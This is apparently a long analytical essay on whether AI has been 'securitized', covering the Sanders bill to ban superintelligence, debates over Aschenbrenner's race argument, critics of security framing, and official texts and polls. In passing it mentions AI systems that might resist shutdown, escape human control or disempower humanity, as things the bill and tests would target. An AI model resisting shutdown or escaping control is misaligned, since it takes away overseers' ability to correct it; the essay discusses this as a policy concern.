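Before introducing *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of the systems it would ban. The summary they had released when they announced the bill covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day as the announcement, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he was right, the earlier wording could have permanently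 banned a product that had just gone on sale. The later wording makes that less likely, though much would still depend on whether officials compared a system with an average person or with the best experts.

A second provision of the Sanders bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems whose training takes 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. Work could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, but it imposes duties such as testing and reporting.

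The sponsors' press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a cabinet-level department with scientific advisers. Its staff would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life cycle. They would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist a shutdown command. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which means they would be forced to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

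The bill has some support inside the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself. He said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity" and that a ban would be a positive change.

### Whether a drastic statute is exceptional

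Sanders says that AI is an existential threat to humanity and "must be treated as such". His remedy is severe, but he is asking Congress to pass it. That keeps it within ordinary politics, because a bill goes through committee, debate and a vote, and judges can later review it.

The severity of a penalty is a poor test of whether a measure is exceptional. Legislatures have long set heavy sentences for making dangerous things. Someone sentenced to 20 years after a public trial, under a law that Congress debated, has had the protection of ordinary procedure, but someone held by police for two days without charge under an emergency decree has not.

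The answer is less certain under Floyd's legal test, which counts a new law as exceptional if it is permissible only because of the threat. Perhaps people would tolerate prison terms for training software only if they feared for their survival. But Congress restricts products and licenses businesses for much less serious reasons, so it is hard to show that the threat alone makes the bill permissible.

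The pause is the part most open to abuse. Its length depends on when a department that does not yet exist is fully staffed and has finished its rules. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by rushing out weak rules, without declaring an emergency. This transfers discretion to the executive, but Congress could limit it by setting a deadline or requiring a vote to extend the pause.

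So far the relevant audience has not accepted the proposal. Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and had not moved by early December. The title refers to a floor speech in which Sanders claimed a power that belongs to the president. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, and Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January. He will then need to persuade colleagues who may accept that AI is dangerous but prefer milder rules.

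### The argument of *Against Aschenbrenner*

People who ask governments to protect humanity from AI compete with people who ask the same governments to win an AI race. Deogin fears that calls to win the race will crowd out calls to protect humanity, a concern drawn from Sears's 2023 doctoral thesis, which covers cases from atomic energy to biodiversity loss. National securitization usually leads a state to seek a favourable balance of power, while protecting humanity tends to require mutual restraint and some limits on sovereignty. Officials determined to lead in AI can hardly agree to a moratorium or work with a rival in a joint laboratory.

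Deogin applies this to Aschenbrenner's plan to gain a lead and then use part of it for safety. Officials who had justified years of effort by the need to win would have to stop thinking that way just as they were succeeding. History gives little reason to expect that they would. The Manhattan Project continued after the Nazi bomb project had failed, and during the Cold War American officials feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. The argument is good because it holds whether or not China is close behind.

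Deogin's argument about cost has held up less well. Deogin suggested that AGI might be so expensive that only a frightened government would pay for it. If so, less talk of national survival would leave more time before AGI and make a pause easier. Yet private companies have kept building without a government project, and Sanders complains in his own press release that they are investing hundreds of billions of dollars.

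The argument also has a logical gap. Sears defines the failure of a macrosecuritization partly as the failure to get states to reduce the danger enough. Deogin reasons that if national securitization leads to this failure, it is dangerous by definition. But a definition cannot show that national securitization does lead to this failure. Showing that requires evidence from the historical cases and reasons to think that AI resembles them.

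In a comment on the essay, Stephen Clare objected that Deogin treats the matter as a choice between narratives and neglects incentives. If the temptation to break a treaty and race ahead is as strong as Aschenbrenner thinks, changing the language will not remove it. Clare added that Aschenbrenner cared about American security largely as a means of safeguarding humanity's future, so counting how often he used each word could mislead.

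Deogin admitted missing Aschenbrenner's passage on treaties but answered that its pessimism about them depends on a particular theory of how states behave. If states mainly want security, and none can be sure of winning, they may prefer a stable agreement to a race. On the second point, Deogin replied that racing in the name of humanity would have the same effects as racing for the nation.

Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was far too dismissive of cooperation. But he wanted an argument, which Deogin had not supplied, that securitization is more dangerous on balance than an attempt at cooperation that might fail, which could bring its own risks, including the spread of the technology and stable authoritarian rule. Another commenter, Charlie Harrison, suggested that military and economic incentives could do as much as rhetoric to make AI a security issue. If so, critics of Aschenbrenner should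 worry less about his rhetoric and more about those incentives.

In the same exchange, Deogin conceded that the argument will not convince someone who thinks that cooperation is very difficult, that AI is fairly easy to control, and that an American lead offers the best future. The two sides really differ on these beliefs. Deogin argues persuasively that a national contest closes off options, but less persuasively that an appeal to humanity would open them. The essay also barely examines whether securitization on behalf of humanity might itself shut down ordinary regulation, though it predicts a milder effect.

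### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry doubt that a larger referent object makes securitization safer. They object mainly that nobody can speak for humanity from a neutral position. Whoever declares humanity in danger also helps decide who counts as part of it, what it needs and which measures will protect it. They fear that a small security elite, working through existing international hierarchies, could present its own interests as everyone's. Schmitt had similarly warned that whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat.

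Critics support this objection with history. People who spoke for civilization have excluded others as "savages", and more recently liberal states have justified wars and interventions as securing human life. Treating humanity as one vulnerable population can also hide how unequally people create and suffer extreme dangers. The field that studies existential risk is open to some of this suspicion because it has received large sums from wealthy private donors. The extinction statement is too, because its signatories included the heads of companies building AI.

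They also distinguish threats from risks. An existential risk may be distant and uncertain, and if governments respond to every such risk as they would to an immediate threat, emergency measures could spread into much of ordinary life. Hobson and Corry cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which the fear that some future invention will make mass destruction easy leads to planetary surveillance and pre-emptive policing. They also doubt that Sears can simply move the logic of security from the nation to the planet, because that logic developed with sovereign states and their enemies and may bring the idea of a world state with it.

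Sears's critics agree that security scholars lacked a framework for threats to humanity, and they credit him with asking what security should mean when disasters cross every border. They also insist that the world remains divided into many unequal political communities. A defender of Sears can reply that this division, which makes it easy for a powerful state to pose as humanity's representative, also makes it hard for anyone to rule in humanity's name. For example, a treaty that needs the consent of both Washington and Beijing gives neither of them Schmitt's power to decide alone.

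The defender can add that national securitization has the same fault, since a president who speaks for the nation also chooses whose safety matters, and foreigners do not count at all. Besides, the danger that Hobson and Corry describe comes mostly from certain measures. Monitoring everyone's computer would give governments enormous power over ordinary people, but a ban on training superintelligence would mainly restrict a few companies. Deogin notes that a moratorium on AGI would affect far fewer people than drastic action on climate change. Enforcement might still widen if small groups could eventually afford the necessary computing.

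This reply works well for an agreement that many countries negotiate but less well for a rule that one country imposes. The Sanders bill contains the beginnings of both, since it would commit the United States to seek international agreements and to use policies such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The press release lists overthrowing the federal government among the ways an AI system might "destroy or disempower humanity." An American legislator has good reason to worry about that, but most of humanity does not live under the federal government. People abroad who lost access to chips because of an American export control would have had no vote on it.

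## The case for keeping AI in ordinary politics

Aschenbrenner and Sanders disagree about whom AI endangers, but both say that survival is at stake. Some critics think such language does harm whichever version prevails. They want legislatures, regulators and courts to handle AI. Someone who thinks a badly tested AI system might kill thousands of people can still want an elected assembly to decide in public what to do about it, as it would with a dangerous drug.

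### Wæver's preference, applied to AI

Wæver preferred desecuritization partly because leaders can invoke security for their own benefit, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells extend that suspicion to AI. An official who says the nation's survival depends on AI is usually also asking for more money, more secrecy and fewer objections. Some of those requests may be reasonable, but it is harder for outsiders to tell which ones if the official can answer every question by pointing to the danger.

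Much of the harm that AI might do has no enemy behind it. The same is true of pollution, which Wæver thought a poor fit for security thinking. A hospital may buy software that misreads scans, or a company may release a system that its engineers don't understand. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that framing AI as a threat steers money towards particular strategic interests and away from a government's other priorities, while a constant sense of crisis strengthens surveillance.

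These reasons support a presumption against securitizing AI, but not a ban. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves accept that a measure adopted out of national fear can also make other countries safer, and they think the effects depend largely on how officials describe the threat and how they then act. Anyone who claims that security language does harm by itself therefore has to show how.

### How talk of a race defeats regulation

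In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes one way that security language leads to weaker rules. The belief behind it, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", is that each month of extra speed adds more to national security than oversight could by removing risks, so a country should win first and write the rules later. The damage begins when politicians and companies equate leadership in AI with national security. For legislators, the question of how much testing a developer should do, which has many legitimate answers, then becomes a yes-or-no question about national survival, and leniency towards companies looks like the only patriotic answer.

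Abiri finds the argument in both politics and business. When announcing a 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz said that America would beat China through innovation and should not burden developers with "European-style regulations". OpenAI told the federal government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and it proposed a voluntary partnership with Washington. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but it never became law. The argument is older than the current boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

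The Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers substantially, and getting there first makes a country safer. Abiri disputes all three. On a leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity at the time. This is good evidence against a senator's expectation of a lasting lead in chatbots, but weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which a system automates AI research and pulls away from its rivals within months.

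Abiri cites drug review as evidence that regulation need not be slow. The median American review took 26.6 months before Congress reformed the process in 1992, and about ten months in the decade to 2022, when regulators were also approving more drugs. He credits fixed deadlines, clear standards of evidence and proper funding. He also admits that bad rules can be expensive, citing the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs. Still, ten months is a long time in a contest where, by his own account, leads last only months. He would have to answer that such a short lead is not worth much.

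On the last assumption, Abiri argues that a race without rules spreads tools for propaganda and biological weapons, and could end with AI systems that nobody controls. He therefore defends regulation as the better way to keep a nation safe, which is far from desecuritization. Legislators who fear China may find his case easier to accept than Wæver's. But a legislator who votes for safety rules to protect the nation may drop them as soon as an official says the nation needs to develop AI faster.

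China complicates his account. Abiri reports that Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest between great powers, and that in 2023 their regulators dropped a licensing requirement from draft rules on generative AI. Yet the final rules kept security assessments and strict controls on content, and Baidu waited about six months for its chatbot's assessment. These requirements undermine the American claim that Chinese companies face no rules. They also show that a government can describe AI as a race and still regulate it, at least when it has its own political reasons to.

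### How safety standards slip

A country can keep its safety rules and still accept more danger if the people who apply the rules lower the standard. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, think this is happening with AI because nobody has publicly agreed on a risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must act. They contrast AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered similar to the risks of everyday life. He believed engineers should estimate a risk and society's representatives should decide whether to accept it. Starr developed his methods during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so a race with China is a poor reason to abandon them.

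Without a public threshold, AI developers set their own. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers justify looser thresholds by pointing to the AI race and to speculative dangers to humanity, and that they borrow terms from safety engineering but change their meaning. A "safety case", for instance, is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The evidence can include specific failure rates. Under one common industrial scale, an emergency shut-off with the lowest rating may fail up to one time in ten when needed, and one with the highest rating no more than once in 10,000. AI companies' safety frameworks instead contain assurances that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or specifying how unlikely it must be. An official who recognises the term "safety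 case" may approve a system believing it has met the older standard.

Khlaaf and Myers West give stronger evidence that standards have fallen than that a technological race with China is the cause. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate these models for defence. The task force looked at general capabilities, which are a poor guide to whether a model is fit for a particular mission, and its work ended with a new unit devoted to "rapid user-centric experimentation". Khlaaf and Myers West also describe an Israeli algorithm that used mobile-phone data to estimate how many civilians were near a target in Gaza. It didn't account for phones that were switched off or for children who had none. That flaw is alarming, but Israel was fighting a war, so the case can't show that the race with China lowered anyone's standards.

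The charge is weaker still against people who warn of extinction. Many of the scientists who signed the letters described in the previous section wanted to halt development for months or longer, not to speed up adoption. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry that frightened officials will tolerate a high chance of catastrophe, which is much the same complaint that Khlaaf and Myers West make. The charge fits companies that sell to armed forces much better than it fits campaigners for a pause.

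### How stories of catastrophe shift power

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) criticises stories in which AI escapes human control. Such stories suggest that little time is left to act. Attaching a probability to one makes its author look like an expert on the future and implies that somebody must respond. Politicians and the public have limited attention, so focusing on a hypothetical superintelligence leaves them less for companies' market power and police use of AI against vulnerable groups. AI companies also benefit, because a warning that their own product might overpower humanity attracts attention.

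According to Bareis and colleagues, the story is already shifting power and creating "political lock-in effects". They mention that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023, and that Bengio later chaired a working group on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They also cite California's bill SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for AI models and made companies legally liable.

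These examples show some influence but no lock-in, which would mean that later governments struggled to reverse a policy. California's governor vetoed SB 1047. The study's main work, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers, can't show lock-in either, because it examines how scholars argue, not what legislatures do. It does find a real weakness in those papers, almost none of which discuss the chips, money and institutions that an uncontrollable AI would depend on. SB 1047 also weakens the general case against security language, because the fear of catastrophe led to a proposal for testing duties and legal liability, which are the kind of ordinary regulation Abiri wants.

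### Whether one theory can cover opposite fears

Wæver feared that governments would have too much power, while more recent critics mostly fear that companies will have too few rules. In the extreme, the first fear leads to the planetary surveillance of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, and the second to laboratories that nobody regulates at all. Critics blame the same security language for both, which may seem suspicious.

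According to one theory, a speaker who persuades an audience that survival is at stake puts one goal above all others, and whoever can claim to deliver that goal gains freedom to act. Companies gain this freedom if survival seems to depend on speed, because they build the systems, while security agencies gain it if survival seems to depend on control. Both can happen together, as in Aschenbrenner's proposal, which would exempt his project from the usual regulators and put its researchers under constant monitoring.

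But the theory does not predict which of these will happen, and it describes the second much better than the first. Deregulation is seldom an exceptional measure. When Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI in early 2025, he used a normal power of his office, and a Congress that votes to override state laws is following its own rules. Abiri describes people using security language to win an ordinary political argument. If he is right, the public debate gets worse, but it continues, and voters can elect people who will restore the rules. Mass surveillance is harder to undo, since the government may be watching the people who want to end it.

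### Rules like those for medicines and aircraft

The critics mostly propose familiar regulation instead. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend moving from threat framing to risk framing, and eventually to ordinary politics. Following Corry, they expect officials could then discuss security without claiming that survival is at stake, and weigh it alongside social and economic aims.

Aviation shows what such rules might look like. Before an aircraft can carry passengers, its manufacturer needs a type certificate, which a regulator issues after checking the design against specific airworthiness requirements. Khlaaf and Myers West stress that no regulator certifies vehicles in general, because the acceptable risk depends on where and how people will use them. By the same logic, an AI regulator would approve a system for a named use, such as reading X-rays. The law would set a maximum failure rate,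 and the regulator would ask for a comfortable margin of safety below it. Developers would report their test results, independent auditors would check them, and the regulator could withdraw its approval if the system did worse in hospitals than in trials.

General-purpose models fit this scheme badly, since the same model might draft a school essay and help run a power station. A regulator could license the riskier uses one by one and require reports on the underlying model. Biden's 2023 executive order did the latter, requiring developers of models above a certain threshold to report how they trained them and the results of their evaluations. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that many proposed AI rules of this kind need no securitization, because similar duties are standard for medicines and aircraft. The reporting duty was ordinary, but it would have had firmer support in a statute than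 in an executive order, which Biden's successor revoked with one of his own.

However, they think AI would probably have to be securitized before a government or an international agency could register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability. They don't explain why. Registration alone cannot be the reason, since aircraft are routinely registered.

The more likely reason is the number of people officials would have to watch. A trained model is a file, so it is easier to hide than an aircraft, and building one of a given capability keeps getting cheaper. Abiri cites an estimate that the cost of matching GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, fell from $4.6 million that year to $450,000 by 2022. At that rate, a rule that covered a few companies at first could soon cover universities, small firms and hobbyists. To find anyone who had not registered, officials would need to know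 what was running on many private computers. Few legislatures would authorise such monitoring unless their members were badly frightened.

The prediction is plausible, but whether it holds depends on how a registration scheme treats people who are not selling anything. China's scheme, which had approved 346 generative AI services by March 2025, applies to products offered to the public. A democratic legislature could adopt a similar limit, along with stronger rights of appeal, without giving anyone the power to search a student's laptop. It would have to accept that some capable models would go unregistered.

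### Whether ordinary politics is too slow

Aschenbrenner would reply that none of this can be ready in time. Khlaaf and Myers West partly concede this, saying that a society can take "years or decades" to agree on how much risk to accept. If AI systems could transform military power within a year, a safety standard that took a decade to negotiate would come too late.

Some of the delay in regulating AI comes from the race argument itself. Abiri reports that British ministers postponed a comprehensive AI bill because they worried that overly prescriptive rules might scare off investment. American supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws wanted to stop new rules for ten years. People who block regulation because of a race can't fairly cite the lack of regulation as proof that ordinary politics doesn't work.

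Ordinary procedures can also be quicker than people expect. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They had already paused some experiments voluntarily, and they agreed on levels of containment that matched the danger of the work. The US government issued guidelines based on their conclusions in July 1976. Abiri uses the case to show that dangerous research can continue under careful controls. The guidelines also came quickly, but a small group of scientists who wanted to be cautious is easier to organise than rival companies with billions of dollars at stake.

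A legislature may need years to pass a law, but a regulator that already has the power to suspend a licence can do so the same afternoon. This answers the objection about speed for dangers that lawmakers have foreseen, if they pass the law before the danger arrives.

A lack of evidence is harder to overcome than a lack of time. Khlaaf and Myers West want numerical thresholds, whereas Bareis and colleagues distrust numbers attached to events that have never happened. Both positions are sensible, and together they show a limit of ordinary regulation. Regulators can count how often software misreads a scan, but they have no such data on superintelligent systems escaping. Among the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that one type of AI system could cut the risk of existential catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Dung argues that AI will permanently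 disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Officials could not set a safety standard by averaging these two estimates.

Ordinary regulation can at best act early on warning signs here. For example, a law could require tests of whether a model resists shutdown and forbid its release if it does. Abiri favours controls before release because he thinks nobody could recall or repair a misaligned AGI afterwards. Controls on release would not help if the danger arose during training, inside a company's own data centre. Aschenbrenner's forecast is strongest in that case, and the critics have little to offer unless the law already covers training.

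### Whether managing risk becomes permanent

Risk management might also last too long, since nobody can declare a possible danger over. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells raise this objection against their own proposal. They cite work by Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster on terrorism and warn that risk framing can spread a vague sense of insecurity through public and private life until it seems normal. People may then police themselves. For example, a university might cancel a harmless AI project because its lawyers are nervous, without any official having to forbid it.

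Routine decisions can escape scrutiny more easily than dramatic ones. A declaration of emergency makes the news, but a change to a testing standard in a technical annex usually doesn't. Experts may write the standard, and most of the people who understand it may work for the regulated companies. Khlaaf and Myers West add that corporate secrecy and military classification can together keep outsiders from checking how a system performs. Starr regarded such decision-making by technical experts as a sign of autocracy. Risk framing could give experts this power even if no one claims that survival is at stake.

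But permanence is not a fault in itself. Drug approval has lasted for generations, and few people consider it a state of emergency. Congress reformed it in 1992 and again in 2012, and scholars still argue about whether it should give more weight to innovation. AI regulation could stay open to politics in the same way if regulators published their thresholds, legislators had to renew the law periodically, and people could challenge decisions in court. A reporting rule for a few large developers could meet these conditions fairly easily, but a secret programme that searched private computers for unregistered models would not, even if officials called it risk management.

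## What official texts and opinion polls show

Whether AI needs to be kept in ordinary politics or brought back to it depends on whether it has already been securitized. That has happened if someone has claimed that survival is at stake, demanded an exceptional measure, and persuaded the relevant audience to accept both. Official documents are the natural place to look for the claim and the demand, and opinion polls offer some evidence of whether the audience has accepted them. Most of the evidence from both is American.

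### Twenty-five American texts

In the most detailed study of the language, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 "speech acts", meaning documents and public statements from people or bodies with the authority to shape debate. The texts came from US government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, CNN and *The New York Times*. To find the government texts, the researchers searched the websites of departments such as State and Homeland Security and kept documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats.

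The researchers labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "security", "risk" and "adversary". They took most of the codes from securitization theory and added others after a first round of reading. Then they counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Security" was the most common, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Militarization" appeared 575 times, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255.

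In these texts, talk of enemies tends to go with military language, and talk of catastrophe with ways of controlling the technology. "Adversary" coincided with "militarization" 18 times but with "regulation" only once, whereas "regulation" coincided with "risk" 66 times. "Catastrophic" coincided with "control" 41 times and never with "militarization".

The contrast is clearest between a report by the National Security Commission on AI, a body created to advise the president and Congress, and Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the first as the Commission's interim report of November 2019. In that report, "militarization" made up 10.67 per cent of the codes they assigned to passages and "regulation" 3.34 per cent. They also counted 696 references to China. In Biden's order, "militarization" made up 1.60 per cent of codes and "regulation" 20.32 per cent.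 The most common code in the order was "risk", at 42.24 per cent.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the Commission used threat framing and Biden used risk framing. They attribute the difference mainly to each institution's purpose. A national security commission's job is to look for adversaries, while the White House has to run a whole government and already has regulatory tools. Two of the 25 texts used neither framing. One of them, a State Department text from September 2024 based on an event about AI and sustainable development, mentioned no enemy, no future danger and nothing in need of protection.

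The researchers also considered whether the president's politics mattered, since most of the threat-based documents dated from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. Trump's 2019 order on AI had a section on protecting the American advantage in the technology, but his 2020 order on the government's own use of AI read more like Biden's. The researchers call the evidence inconclusive. The Commission's report and Biden's order differ in author, purpose, president and year, and ChatGPT was released between them, so comparing the two cannot show why one is framed around threat and the other around risk.

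Outside government, most scientific and technical texts treated humanity as the referent object. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety as risk framing on behalf of humanity, because the scientists asked for governance without calling for extraordinary measures. They class the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction as threat framing, also on behalf of humanity. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays and Project 2025, a conservative policy agenda, were exceptions that presented China as the danger and the United States as the country to protect.

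### What the counts leave open

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose texts that were already about security or risk, so their study can compare kinds of security language but can't show how much of the government's writing about AI concerns security. The sample is also small and ends in 2024, before Trump returned to office and before the alarms of 2026. They do not report having a second person code the texts independently, so it is unclear how far the numbers depend on one reader's judgement.

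A code can also capture a document's subject when the researcher wants to measure its attitude. The highest military score reported in the study, 43.7 per cent, belongs to a 2020 report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which prepares background papers for members of Congress. The study interprets the score as a sign of a stronger focus on immediate threats. But an analyst who describes military uses of AI for legislators will write about the military on most pages, whether or not she thinks the country is in danger. A senator could make a full securitizing move in two sentences, which would add little to the same count.

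The Center for AI Safety's statement shows how much the labels depend on interpretation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as threat framing partly because it compares AI to nuclear war, a danger that has led governments to take exceptional measures. But the signatories named no remedy, so someone who required an explicit demand for exceptional measures would classify it differently.

For the same reason, the study is stronger evidence that officials treat AI as a security matter than that they have claimed it threatens survival. Its nine most frequent codes do not include survival, emergency or exceptional measures. Biden's order mentions "pressing security risks" in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, but it does not say that the nation might not survive. The researchers still count the order as a form of securitization because it gives AI special treatment and refers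 to national security. Under the narrower definition used here, it is risk framing, not a securitizing move.

The counts also don't show what effect the words had. An official can invoke a sweeping legal power in mild language, or mention an enemy 700 times in a document that only recommends a training programme. To learn whether a document changed the rules, a researcher has to read what it ordered and find out whether anyone carried it out.

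### American politicians in 2026

If threat framing follows the president's politics, it should have become more common after Trump returned to office in 2025. The statements he and Jay Clayton made in September 2026 only partly fit that prediction, because both invoked a foreign rival but mostly wanted the government to leave the industry alone.

This combination fits none of the three grammars that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use. It pairs the adversary of threat framing with the measures of ordinary politics, and includes few of the precautions of risk framing. A study that counted references to China would probably place Trump close to the National Security Commission, even though he and the Commission wanted the state to do different things.

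Bernie Sanders did nearly the reverse in a Senate floor speech, combining the vocabulary of threat framing with reasoning closer to risk framing. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* quotes him as saying that AI "is a national emergency" and requires immediate and bold action from Congress. Threat framing usually presents a danger as direct and certain, but Sanders allowed that AI might "proceed safely" without safeguards from Congress and added, "I would rather be safe than sorry."

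Whom Sanders addressed in his speech matters more than his use of the word "emergency". A senator gains no legal powers by calling something a national emergency in a speech, whereas a president can gain them by declaring one. The New Republic describes the speech as a call for Trump to act, but in the passages it quotes, Sanders asks Congress to regulate and to resist lobbying by technology companies. He names "Big Tech oligarchs" as an adversary, but accuses them of keeping Congress from doing its work. If Congress followed his advice, it would hold more hearings and votes on AI than before.

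Sanders made the complaint more openly at a Washington forum in mid-September 2026. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes him as saying that the public has had "virtually no input into the AI revolution" and that a handful of very rich people have made nearly all the decisions. In the Copenhagen School's terms, he was describing an issue that had never properly become political. He was using the language of emergency to bring the issue to the public, whereas Wæver worried about elites who invoke security to take issues away from it. Even so, Sanders's audience could remember the emergency and forget his complaint about public input.

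Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, framed AI more plainly as a risk in a video posted on the day of the forum. He wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules to prevent grave harm, and he asked for mandatory safeguards and thorough testing, which a lawmaker could also request for a new drug.

These few prominent statements can't establish what most American officials think, but they do show that claims of grave danger are easy to find in American politics and that open demands for exceptional measures are much rarer. Of the public arguments described so far, the closest to such a demand comes from Aschenbrenner, who holds no office.

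### China and the Gulf

The contrast between ordinary and exceptional politics assumes a public debate that can be suspended. China has much less public debate, but its officials still try to persuade people. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) examined the central government's statements on AI and argued that the government was securitizing the technology to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. The central government sets general goals and relies on local officials and private firms to work out much of the detail, so it needs their enthusiasm as well as their obedience.

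Zeng attributes the rise of this language to old anxieties about technological backwardness, the leadership's concern for the security of its own rule, and competition with other great powers. He thinks the language helped to convince people inside China but might damage the country's AI industry by making it more inward-looking and nationalistic. This harm differs from the one Wæver feared. The Chinese leadership did not need to invoke "security" to get around a hostile parliament, but it risked losing foreign partners and markets.

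The referent object in China is also broader than military safety. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how ChatGPT's success made Chinese officials anxious both about falling behind and about threats to ideology and the regime. They responded by regulating generative AI while building up domestic systems. A Chinese rule on chatbots can therefore look like ordinary regulation while serving to protect the regime. The success of DeepSeek, one of the domestic systems, later alarmed the United States. Each government saw the other's progress as a threat, a pattern that scholars of international relations call a security dilemma.

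In the Gulf, security may depend less on speeches. In *Securitising AI*, Seloom (2025) studied national strategies, surveillance systems and the policing of major events in Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He argues that these governments use AI both to justify their rule, by presenting it as modernization, and to control people through predictive policing and biometric surveillance, which identifies people by features such as their faces. In his subtitle, he calls the result "routine exceptionality" because measures that would once have seemed exceptional have become part of everyday administration.

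Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans found something similar in European border policy, where officials built up security measures without a dramatic declaration. A surveillance system bought for a sports tournament can stay in place after the visitors go home, because officials who didn't have to declare an emergency to install it don't have to declare an end to one.

The Gulf cases also expose a difficulty in the theory. Tech Policy Press' *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism* describes political and civil freedoms as largely missing across most of the Arab world. Where a ruler can order surveillance without asking a legislature, it's hard to say which rule of ordinary politics he has broken. An observer could instead look for the loss of a smaller constraint, such as a requirement for court permission, a limit on how long police may keep data, or a separation between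 health and police databases. Without such a baseline, calling a Gulf measure "exceptional" can only mean that it would be exceptional in a democracy.

Seloom adds that foreign suppliers, ethical frameworks and bottlenecks outside the region limit what Gulf governments can build. A company that can refuse to sell them chips may therefore have more say over an exceptional measure than their own citizens do. This fits poorly with securitization theory, in which the audience is usually domestic.

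### The European Union

The European Union has both a public debate and a general law on AI, so its officials have less need for emergency language in order to act. They also write security concerns into legislation. *Constructing Security for the Twin Transitions* studies how security is constructed and contested in EU laws that bear on both climate policy and AI, including the AI Act and the Critical Raw Materials Act. As the Critical Raw Materials Act shows, Europeans can also worry about the supplies AI depends on, since computers need minerals from abroad.

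In a speech to the European Parliament in September 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took up the warnings from AI developers, but news outlets described her position differently. *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, from the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, reports that she joined the calls for a pause and invited the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts. *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site Irtafax, describes milder support for caution, along with plans to work with other countries on testing models and giving early warning of danger. In both accounts, she proposed talks and precautions. Digi24 adds that the EU had spent most of the previous year trying to catch up in the AI race, so her officials now had to defend both caution and speed.

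Europeans are also an audience for American security claims. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) describes an attempted securitization in which Americans warn that Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware is a security threat. He leaves open whether European companies, politicians and publics accept the warning or resist it because of commercial ties and good experiences with Chinese products. The case is useful because the speaker and the audience live under different governments, so a European minister can reject the warning without disobeying anyone.

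### What people believe about the danger

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI and human survival in September 2026. The most quoted result came from a survey for Politico by Public First, a London research firm. Politico's summary, as reported by Common Dreams, was that 63 per cent of Americans think AI could destroy humanity one day.

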